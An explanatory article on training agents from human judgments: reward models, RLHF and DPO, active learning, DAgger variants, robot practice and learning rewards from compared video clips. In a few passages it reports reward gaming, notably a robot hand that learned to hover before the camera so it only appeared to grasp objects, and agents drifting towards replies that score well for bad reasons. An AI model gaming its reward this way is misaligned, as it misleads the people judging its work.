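# Labels, reward models and active learning: how human judgments change what an AI agent does

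## How a reviewer's judgment changes an agent's behaviour

Training on human judgments is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's assessments of an AI system's work to change how the system behaves. The system, or *agent*, may steer a robot, play a video game or answer customers' questions. A *reviewer* is anyone whose judgment is used in training, such as a paid annotator, an expert, a member of a company's support staff or a user who clicks a feedback button. Developers use these methods when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a good reply to an annoyed customer, but most people can recognise it.

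Reviewers' judgments can change an agent's behaviour in three main ways. A developer can train the agent directly on reviewers' labels or corrected answers. A developer can also train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict what reviewers prefer, and then train the agent to score well on it. In *active learning*, the developer uses the current model to select which cases reviewers judge next, which has no effect on the agent until the developer uses those judgments in one of the first two ways.

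Chat models made the methods widely known, but human judgments are now only one part of how such models are trained. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, and a large part of the reward comes from automatic checks, such as checking whether a mathematical answer is correct.

### One wrong refusal, three possible judgments

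Suppose an online shop runs a support agent built on a language model. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked nine days ago and asks for a refund. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days, but the agent replies that opened items do not qualify. A reviewer can mark this reply wrong, write the reply the agent should have sent, or pick the better of two candidate replies.

Each kind of judgment produces a different training record. The formats below follow Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to a widely used open-source training library. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, and the *completion* is the text it produces.

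| The reviewer | Training record | Training that accepts the record |
|---|---|---|
| marks the reply wrong | prompt: the kettle message; completion: "Opened items do not qualify."; label: false | methods for single marks, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization |
| writes the right reply | prompt: the kettle message; completion: "I'm sorry it arrived cracked. I have refunded you in full." | supervised fine-tuning |
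| prefers one of two replies | prompt: the kettle message; chosen: the refund; rejected: the refusal | reward-model training, direct preference optimisation |

The records differ in how much information they contain. The mark rules out the refusal but doesn't show whether the agent should have refunded the money, sent a new kettle or asked for a photo. The written reply (a *demonstration*) shows what the agent should have done and provides a training target for every word, but someone who knows the shop's rules has to write it. The choice between two replies (a *comparison*) carries at most one bit of information, but it takes less work from the reviewer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions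 behind the approach.

Lambert also points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen. If both candidate replies refuse the refund and one is more polite, the polite refusal is recorded as chosen. Training on that record could make the agent more courteous but no more correct. The problem gets worse if a developer uses Hugging Face's tool for splitting a comparison into two separately labelled replies, because the polite refusal is then labelled simply as a good reply. Turning a single mark into a comparison requires a second reply, which the mark does not contain.

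### From the record to changed weights

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that switches the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The support agent's policy is a neural network, a long calculation with very many adjustable values called *weights*. It takes in the conversation so far and gives every possible next word a probability. Training changes the agent's behaviour by changing those weights.

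Training uses a number called the *loss* to measure how badly the policy currently fits the record. For a demonstration, the standard loss in the RLHF Book's *Definitions* takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each word in the record, and adds these up. If the reviewer wrote "refunded" where the agent gave that word a probability of 0.02, the word adds 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it would have added 0.7. Google's *Linear regression*, a page from an introductory course, describes the rest of training as a repeated cycle of calculating the loss, finding the direction to move the weights that lowers it, and moving them a small amount in that direction. Each such move is a *gradient step*.

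Google's example begins with random weights near zero. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) runs the same cycle on a model that already writes fluent text, so it redirects existing abilities instead of building them from nothing. Training changes weights that every reply depends on, rather than storing the kettle reply as a rule. A step that makes "refunded" more likely in that reply therefore also shifts the reply to a customer with a chipped teapot, as the shop wants. It may also shift the reply to a customer who dropped the kettle, which the shop doesn't want.

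The second path, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses a reward model. This is another network, usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced, and it gives a single score to any pair of prompt and reply. Gradient steps adjust it until chosen replies tend to score above rejected ones, using the formula from the experiments on compared video clips. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, as Liu and colleagues note. The agent then writes new replies to messages that no reviewer has read, the reward model scores them, and further gradient steps make high-scoring replies more probable.

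A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons can score any number of new replies with no reviewer present. But the score is only a stand-in for the reviewer's judgment, so the agent can drift towards replies that score well for bad reasons. Developers commonly guard against this with a penalty that grows as the agent's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. They set the penalty's strength. According to Lambert, a strong penalty keeps the agent close to its starting point, while a weak one leaves it more room to pursue higher scores.

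The same judgment can be used to train a model in more than one way. *Training Pipeline*, a set of teaching notes from Calvin University, gives an example in which a model produces several completions to a question about the capital of France, including a multiple-choice list and the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." A person picks the sentence. The simplest way to use that choice is to fine-tune the model on the sentence as if someone had written it as a demonstration. The alternative is to train a reward model on the rankings.

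Another method, *preference fine-tuning*, uses the rejected reply but no reward model. It adjusts the policy to increase the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the starting model. The best-known form is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Liu and colleagues consider DPO substantially simpler to implement, but they add that it still assumes a single hidden score lies behind people's choices. They say a separate reward model can be better when data are scarce or that assumption is wrong.

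Whichever path the developer takes, a successful round of training makes the data it used less relevant, because the agent now writes different replies. For preference data, Lambert reports a working assumption that the best judgments are about outputs from the current model or a closely related one, but concedes that the need for this "is not well documented".

### Which cases reviewers judge

Choosing which cases reviewers judge is a separate decision from choosing how to use their judgments. If the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month and can pay for 500 judgments, it might pick 500 requests at random, take the ones that led to complaints, or use active learning. In each case, reviewers can still mark, write or compare responses, and the developer can still use the records in any of the ways described above. A developer can therefore use active learning and a reward model together.

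Researchers combine active learning with both labels and reward models. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, select cases for yes-or-no labels. Liu and colleagues treat active learning as choosing which comparisons to request for a reward model and which reviewers to ask. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use one method for both labels and comparisons, because "is reply A better than reply B?" is a yes-or-no question about a pair.

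The loop is short. Here it is for a shop whose model predicts whether a refund is due, following the algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues set out:

1. **Predict.** The current model, trained on the requests that already have labels, gives each unjudged request a probability that a refund is due.
2. **Rank.** A *selection rule* (researchers also say "acquisition function") turns each prediction into a priority. The simplest rule puts the predictions nearest 0.5 at the top.
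3. **Ask.** A reviewer labels the top request, which moves from the unjudged pool to the training set.
4. **Retrain.** The model trains on the enlarged set, and the loop starts again until the budget runs out.

Developers usually request labels in batches because retraining a large network after every label takes too much computation. A batch of the top-ranked messages may contain forty nearly identical ones about cracked kettles, so rules for selecting batches often favour variety as well as rank.

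A deeper weakness is that a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own prediction, need not match how often it is right. Suppose the kettle's owner is due a refund, but the model puts the chance of that at 2%. A rule that prioritises predictions near 0.5 will place this case close to the bottom of the list. Active learning of this kind finds cases where the model is uncertain, so it can miss confident mistakes.

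### Uncertainty that another label can remove

An average prediction of 0.5 can mean that models disagree or that they all find the outcome uncertain. Suppose the shop trains three models, an *ensemble*, to make the same prediction. For a kettle bought through an outside seller, they give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a refund is due. For a message that leaves out the purchase date, all three give 0.5. Both sets average 0.5, so a rule that uses only the average ranks the requests equally. But the models disagree only about the outside seller, and a reviewer's label there would count against at least one of them. If about half of the customers who leave out the date really are within the 30 days, one more label on such a message would do little to improve the prediction.

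Houlsby and colleagues based their selection rule on this contrast. It selects cases where the overall prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident. The score is the entropy of the averaged prediction (1 bit for an even chance, 0 for certainty) minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The first trio scores 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits and the second scores 1 − 1 = 0.

Researchers call the removable part of uncertainty *epistemic* and the irremovable part *aleatoric*. Nguyen and colleagues show that counting similar cases can also distinguish the two, without an ensemble. If the shop has judged two similar requests and granted one, their formulas give an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.62 and an aleatoric uncertainty of about 0.38. With ten granted and ten refused, the figures are roughly 0.33 and 0.67. The best guess for the chance that a request is granted is 0.5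 both times, but twenty cases are much stronger evidence that such requests split evenly.

However, Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement within an ensemble can reflect how the models were trained more than what they have yet to learn. In experiments with one training regime, disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the removable uncertainty did not change. Under another regime, the amount of disagreement depended on a setting for the models' random starting weights. Three models may therefore all predict 0.5 on a question that a single label would settle.

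Young also shows that "removable" depends on where the next label comes from. For example, if every order judged so far is domestic and one unknown rule governs refunds abroad, a thousand more domestic judgments teach the model nothing about that rule, but one judged overseas order reveals it. For the undated message, the agent can instead ask the customer for the date.

Reviewers can also disagree with each other, and collecting more labels is often the wrong response. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. One comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and better guidelines can fix it. The other is inherent in the task, because reviewers must draw on their own beliefs and experience. If two reviewers read the shop's rule on opened goods differently, the shop should rewrite the rule. If one prefers a long apology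 and the other a short one, more labels will only show more precisely how reviewers are split.

People comparing chat replies often disagree over matters of taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies, and found opposing preferences in about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. When they classified samples of these disagreements by hand, the length and detail of the reply played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and errors in only 14% and 24%. Reward models tend to understate such disagreement. One leading model gave its favoured reply an average 76% chance of winning even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, compared with 84% where the annotators agreed on a winner. Training on such scores pushes an agent nearly as strongly towards one side's taste as towards a plain correction.

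### Measuring cost and effect

Comparing these methods takes four measures. Three cover the money and reviewer time required: the price per judgment, the time per judgment, and the number of judgments. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, comparisons may each be quick and cheap but cost more in total than a small set of written replies. An expert's time may also be hard to get at any price.

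The fourth is the change in behaviour on unseen cases. The shop can measure this by comparing the share of new refund requests that the agent wrongly refuses before and after training. It should keep the test requests out of training and draw them at random from ordinary traffic, because a selection rule would pick many unusually hard cases. The shop should also count wrongly granted refunds, since an agent could avoid all wrong refusals by approving every request. Where no single answer is right, as with most chat replies, researchers often use a *win rate*, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. A win rate depends on the judge's taste, so a model can raise it by writing longer replies if the judge likes them.

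## Correcting an agent in situations it reaches itself: DAgger

The shop's support agent answers each message separately, so a bad reply to one customer doesn't change what the next customer writes. A robot or a self-driving car chooses many actions in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A reviewer who only demonstrates good driving therefore never labels the situations that follow bad driving.

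*Imitation learning* trains an agent to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the expert performs the task while the developer records each situation and the action taken in it. Supervised training then fits a policy to those pairs, much as it does with written demonstrations for chat models.

### How small errors compound

*π\*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, explains why imitation can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time but rarely one that succeeds every time. The policy makes a small mistake, such as putting the gripper slightly in the wrong place. That leaves the robot in a situation a little unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake, which takes it even further from anything the expert did. Researchers call this *compounding error*. The company considers it a smaller problem for models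 that produce a fixed output, such as a written answer. But language models now also act in long sequences of steps, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) examines the same problem for them.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much worse the policy can do than the expert. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step receive a penalty between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). Suppose the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. The policy's expected total penalty for the run is then at most the expert's plus T²ε. Roughly, the policy makes Tε mistakes per run, and each can raise the penalty on up to T steps.

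With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the agent makes one mistake per run on average, and the bound allows an extra loss of up to 100² × 0.01 = 100. A run of 100 steps can't lose more than 100, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. An informal argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a more concrete figure by adding up the losses of an agent that never recovers from its first mistake. With the same numbers, the agent loses about 37 steps per run, compared with an average of 1 if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened.

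Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the expert also labels the situations that the agent reaches by itself. The extra cost is then at most uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover in one step, u is 1, and the bound in the example is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, plus the constant. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is 5 plus the constant. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 100 plus the constant.

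The two calculations also use different error rates. For plain imitation, ε is the error rate in situations the expert encounters. For DAgger, it is the error rate of the best single policy across the situations the agent encountered during training, and those situations may be much harder. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the bound depends on "achievable loss at visited states". If no policy of the chosen kind can do well in those situations, ε is large and the bound allows many errors.

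The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have, and it guarantees only that at least one of the policies produced during training is good. The simplest version assumes unlimited runs in every round. For a few runs per round, Ross and colleagues prove a version in which the number of rounds grows with T², though they think a finer analysis could reduce this. The bound covers only the finished policy, so it doesn't guarantee that a half-trained car will drive safely while it collects data.

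### The algorithm line by line

For an agent that learns to steer a racing kart from the image on the screen, DAgger works as follows:

1. The expert drives a lap. The developer records every image with the expert's steering and trains a first policy on these pairs.
2. The current policy drives a lap, and the developer records the images it encounters, including those from just before and after its mistakes.
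3. The expert labels each of these images with the steering that would have been right at that moment.
4. The developer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. The developer trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to line 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the developer tests all the policies and keeps the best one. DAgger differs from plain imitation in line 3, where the expert labels the view from the edge of the track, which a competent driver would never have produced. Line 4 keeps the earlier laps in the training set, so the policy learns ordinary driving as well as recovery.

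Ross and colleagues also allow a mixture in line 2, where the expert's actions control the kart on some fraction of the steps. The developer reduces that fraction each round. Early policies are poor, and without this mixture they can fill the collection with situations that a better policy will never visit.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering labels. The policy was a linear function of the colours in a 25 × 19 pixel image, and it set the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. With plain imitation, the policy didn't improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. An earlier method that mixes policies from several rounds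 still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so labelling took no human time. Each of 20 rounds added 5,000 labels. Plain imitation again stopped improving, because the expert always jumped well before an obstacle and so never demonstrated what to do when Mario was standing right up against one. The imitating policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those moments with the actions needed to get free. These policies travelled an average distance of about 2,980 on stages around 4,200 to 4,300 long, or 3,030 when the expert shared control in the early rounds. Learning was much slower when the expert's share of control fell more slowly.

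The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the agent read words one letter at a time and used its previous guess to help with the next. Accuracy was 82% without the previous letter, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input, so errors compound less and DAgger has less to correct.

### When plain imitation may be enough

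Later theory narrowed DAgger's advantage. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that plain imitation, trained on the expert's actions with the standard loss for language models, can also have a cost that grows only linearly with T. They count errors per run instead of per step. If the agent departs from the expert in 1% of 100-step runs, the average extra cost is at most 1, even if every departure ruins the whole run.

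They show that more demonstrations reduce this share of faulty runs, however long the runs are, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the agent uses one shared network for all steps, and some setting of that network reproduces the expert exactly. Under those conditions, asking the expert for labels during training brings no general improvement. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had already reached a similar conclusion for the worst case.

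The last condition is hard to meet. A linear formula applied to a tiny image probably can't reproduce a human driver exactly, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not account for such mismatches. So we mostly have to find out by experiment whether DAgger helps on a given task, and a fair experiment has to give each method the same number of labels.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares the two kinds of labels for an agent that retrieves objects from clutter. With 26,373 labels on situations from the teacher's own runs, the agent succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on 511 test scenes. With the same number of labels on situations the learner had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. Using 111,555 labels on situations from the teacher's runs, more than four times as many, raised success only to 78.8%.

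### The expert's workload

Those labels can take a lot of work to produce because DAgger requires one for every situation the agent visits. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that many of them are redundant because the policy has already learned what to do in those situations. A planning program can easily supply thousands of redundant labels, but a person can't.

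People also find the labelling unnatural. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that a driver labels a self-driving car's situations by turning a steering wheel that may not control the car. Drivers rely on seeing the effect of each movement to judge the next one. If their steering takes effect only some of the time, the car seems to respond late, and they may overcorrect. This makes the labels worse, and meanwhile a partly trained policy is driving a real car.

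Kelly and colleagues' variant, human-gated DAgger, lets the agent drive until the expert sees it enter an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers become new labels. Kelly and colleagues compared three methods on a two-lane road where the agent had to weave between stationary cars. Each method began with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than the other two, while ordinary DAgger became unstable in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had begun to make the labels less accurate.

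Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. Plain imitation had one collision and six road departures, ordinary DAgger had one of each, and the human-gated version had none. They warn that there was too little driving to draw a firm conclusion from these counts.

Human-gated DAgger reduces the number of labels, but the expert still has to watch the agent throughout. The method also doesn't suit tasks in which danger develops too quickly for a person to react.

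### When the agent asks for help

Alternatively, the agent can request a takeover, which is a form of active learning. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies and calls the expert when their proposed actions disagree, treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty that more training data could remove. ThriftyDAgger also calls the expert when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The expert can do something else until a request arrives.

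An agent that asks for help when it is uncertain may fail to ask in a dangerous situation. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, observe that uncertainty in a dangerous region may be low after the agent has visited it a few times. In their example, a simulated car is pointing the wrong way at two moments, and the uncertainty trigger gives a low probability of calling for help at one of them.

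Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show a similar case: the car in front suddenly turns right and the uncertainty trigger gives no warning. They also show the opposite error, in which the agent keeps requesting help on a curve it can already handle. Each example is a single drive chosen as an illustration, so together they show that both errors happen but not how often.

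Cai and colleagues' own method, AIM, predicts whether the agent is about to act differently from the expert, rather than measuring the agent's uncertainty. A second network learns from past takeovers to score the expert's action −1 and the agent's action +1 wherever the two differ by more than a set tolerance. Training also spreads high scores back to earlier moments, so the agent can ask for help before it makes the mistake. It asks when the score is in the highest 5% of scores from its recent driving. An error that the agent repeats in a familiar place therefore keeps its high score until the agent corrects it.

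The researchers compared the methods in a driving simulator and in a game where the agent finds its way through four rooms. They limited the steps requiring the expert's attention to 2,000.

| Method | What triggers a takeover | Success, driving | Success, four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | nothing; the expert acts throughout | 33% | 1% |
| Human-gated DAgger | the expert's judgment | 61% | 20% |
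| EnsembleDAgger | disagreement between policies | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | disagreement or a low chance of success | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | predicted difference from the expert | 82% | 63% |
| The expert | – | 84% | 78% |

In driving, the two uncertainty triggers did no better than an expert who watched every step. AIM came close to the expert's own success rate. However, the expert in all these runs was a trained neural network, which doesn't get tired, react late or give inconsistent answers from one day to the next. The comparison therefore measures how well each trigger selects situations, but not how interruptions affect a real person.

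Even when an agent is right to ask for help, the timing of the expert's takeover affects how well it performs after training. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one simulated robot policy on takeovers that began at six different points in a drawer-opening task, with the same number of expert actions each time. After training, the success rate was 42% with immediate takeover and 78% with takeover at step 80. An early takeover uses many of the expert actions on movements the robot already performs well. If the expert takes over too late, the recording may begin after the part the robot needed to learn.

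Zhao and colleagues' method uses the start of each takeover to adjust when the system next requests help. If the expert's first movement reverses what the robot was doing, the system requests help sooner. If the robot would have made the same movements as the expert, the system waits longer. The method had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 simulated settings, but a program again played the expert and a fixed rule simulated human-gated takeover.

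### Robots that learn from corrections and from practice

Physical Intelligence uses real human takeovers to train π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model. This is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arms. The company first trains it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot then practises, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong, as in human-gated DAgger.

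According to the company, corrections work well for obvious mistakes, but their quality depends on the operator choosing the right moment to intervene and then making good movements. Corrections also can't easily make a robot faster than its teacher. The company therefore wanted the robot to learn from its unassisted attempts too, including the failures. Copying a failed attempt would teach the robot to fail, so the training needs to distinguish the good actions in an attempt from the bad ones. This can be difficult because when the robot struggles to insert the espresso machine's filter holder, the mistake may have been picking it up at the wrong angle much earlier.

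The technical paper *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a *value function*, a second network that estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and a failure is counted as having a very long time remaining. Suppose the value function estimates 300 steps remaining and, 50 steps later, 200. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the actions in between have an *advantage* of +50. If the estimate is still 300 after those 50 steps, their advantage is −50.

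The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with text attached to each action that marks its advantage as positive if it exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise. During use, the developers always set this text to positive, to prompt the policy for the kind of action that made good progress in training. Amin and colleagues mark every correction from the operator as positive, however, whatever the value function estimates. They acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that interrupting a robot can be disruptive.

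Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and a varied laundry task. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours continuously. For box assembly, each of two rounds of practice used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with an operator ready to intervene. After the second round, the robot folded and labelled a box within ten minutes in about 90% of attempts.

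It is harder to say how much of this came from the corrections. On a task of folding T-shirts and shorts, training on only corrections and demonstrations gave worse results than training that also included unassisted attempts. Two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts each, without corrections, increased T-shirt folding speed by about 50%. Amin and colleagues report that the relative usefulness of corrections and unassisted attempts varies by task, and that using both generally works best.

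In another test, they laid shirts out in a way that often made the earlier policy fold them wrongly, and required the collar to end up centred and facing upwards. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, raised the success rate to 97%. People still had to mark the result of each attempt and set up the next one.

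## Learning a reward from compared video clips

DAgger works only if someone can name the right action in each situation the agent reaches, and for some tasks nobody can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. To use DAgger, an expert would have had to give the right force for each of three joints at least ten times a second. Instead, a person watched about 900 pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip.

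This work brought reward models to *deep reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after each step and gradually becomes more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. "Deep" means the policy is a neural network with many layers. Usually a programmer writes the reward as a formula, or a game provides it as the score. Christiano and colleagues replaced this reward with the output of a reward model trained on comparisons. Others had tried this on much simpler tasks, often with features of the situation that a programmer had chosen by hand.

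### Recognising a better backflip

Judging a performance takes less skill than giving one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people trained an agent by rating its actions as it played, and then tried the task themselves. The agent did better than its trainers, which an agent that only copies demonstrations is unlikely to do.

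Writing a formula for a good backflip is also hard. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one that took two hours to write. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on the robot's height and a few other measurements. The robot trained with this formula did flip, but much less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons, which took a reviewer less than an hour.

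During that hour of reviewing, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. A person scoring every step would have had to watch all of it, and some Atari games need thousands of hours. The reward model scores the steps that the person doesn't review.

But people can recognise only what they can see. A robot hand that OpenAI trained to grasp objects learned instead to hover between the camera and its target, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped reviewers judge depth. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for large forces from the standard formulas for the simulated robots, because reviewers can't see forces in a video.

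### Acting, comparing and refitting at once

Three processes run at the same time:

1. **The policy acts.** The agent moves around in the simulator or plays the game. The reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect higher scores.
2. **A person compares.** The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. The reviewer picks the left or the right clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The system discards pairs with that last answer.
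3. **The reward model is refitted.** Supervised training adjusts the reward model to predict the choices collected so far, and the first process then uses the updated model.

The three processes run at the same time. Reviewers judge more often early on, when the reward model has learned almost nothing. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons used clips of an untrained agent moving at random. The rate then fell, and once the agent had trained for twice as long, reviewers were making roughly half as many comparisons per step. In the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, to give enough weight to judgments of the agent's current play.

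### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives every step a number, but reviewers only ever say which clip is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the two. Add up the reward model's numbers over the first clip and call the sum R₁, and do the same for the second clip to get R₂. Now assume that a reviewer's chance of choosing a clip is proportional to exp(R), which means the number 2.718 raised to the power R. The two chances must add up to 1, so the chance of choosing the first clip is

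P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(R₁) gives the second, which depends only on the difference between the sums. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. For text, a single score for the whole reply replaces the sum, as Liu and colleagues show.

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices would favour the first clip.

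Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Let μ be 1 if the reviewer chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss for one comparison, the *cross-entropy*, is

−μ ln P − (1 − μ) ln(1 − P).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the reviewer chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. The slope of this loss with respect to the gap R₁ − R₂ is P − μ, which is −0.27 after the expected choice and +0.73 after the surprising one. A surprising choice therefore changes the gap nearly three times as strongly, in the opposite direction. Because the reviewer never says which moment made a clip better, the model can separate good moments from bad ones only by fitting many comparisons in which they appear in different combinations.

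Reviewers also sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. The prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. This correction matters mainly when the gap in predicted reward is large. If the gap is 10 and the reviewer picks the worse clip by accident, the loss is 3 instead of the 10 given by the plain formula, so a single mistake does much less damage to the reward model.

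### Do people judge clips by adding up rewards?

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this looks wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In another, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has a higher total because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

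One test of this used a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Fifty people who had learned the game's rewards gave 1,812 judgments. Guessing 50% every time has a loss of 0.69. Predicting from the summed rewards reduced the loss to 0.62, and predicting from *regret*, which measures how far the actions fell short of the best available ones, reduced it to 0.57. So people's choices depended on where a clip was heading, although neither formula predicted them very well.

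A developer can change how reviewers judge clips instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to judge by either total reward or regret, and their choices moved towards the rule they had learned. When people learned the rule in one game and then judged clips from another, only the training on total reward carried over. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to work out in an unfamiliar game. The 2017 reviewers may have been influenced in a similar way, since their instructions were to consider only events they saw in the clip.

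Since only the gap between the sums matters, comparisons also can't show whether the reward for every step should be 1 higher. This is harmless if every run lasts equally long, but Knox and colleagues point out that if reaching a goal ends the run, such a shift can reverse the agent's best behaviour. An agent that gets −1 per step should reach the goal quickly, while one that gets +1 should stay away from it forever, even though both rewards predict the same choices between clips. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, though they did so because ending a run whenever the robot falls over would itself tell the agent something about the task.

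### Robots, Atari games and new behaviours

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues chose eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a reward formula or a score, and hid these from the agent. In the games, they blacked out the part of the screen that displays the score. Most reviewers were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. For the games, the researchers also asked them to play for five minutes before comparing clips. An average comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers also used a simulated reviewer, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

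On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, although it was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues think this may be because the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. The exception was the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human comparisons worked clearly better, apparently because the reviewers were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. These estimates are rough because each result with human reviewers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the reviewing for two of the tasks.

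The Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the game score. Agents trained on simulated comparisons reached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human reviewers gave 5,500 comparisons per game. Agents trained on these mostly performed similarly to or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated comparisons, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated comparisons.

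In Qbert, the agent trained on people's comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has almost no score to learn from. People comparing the clips tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat the one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

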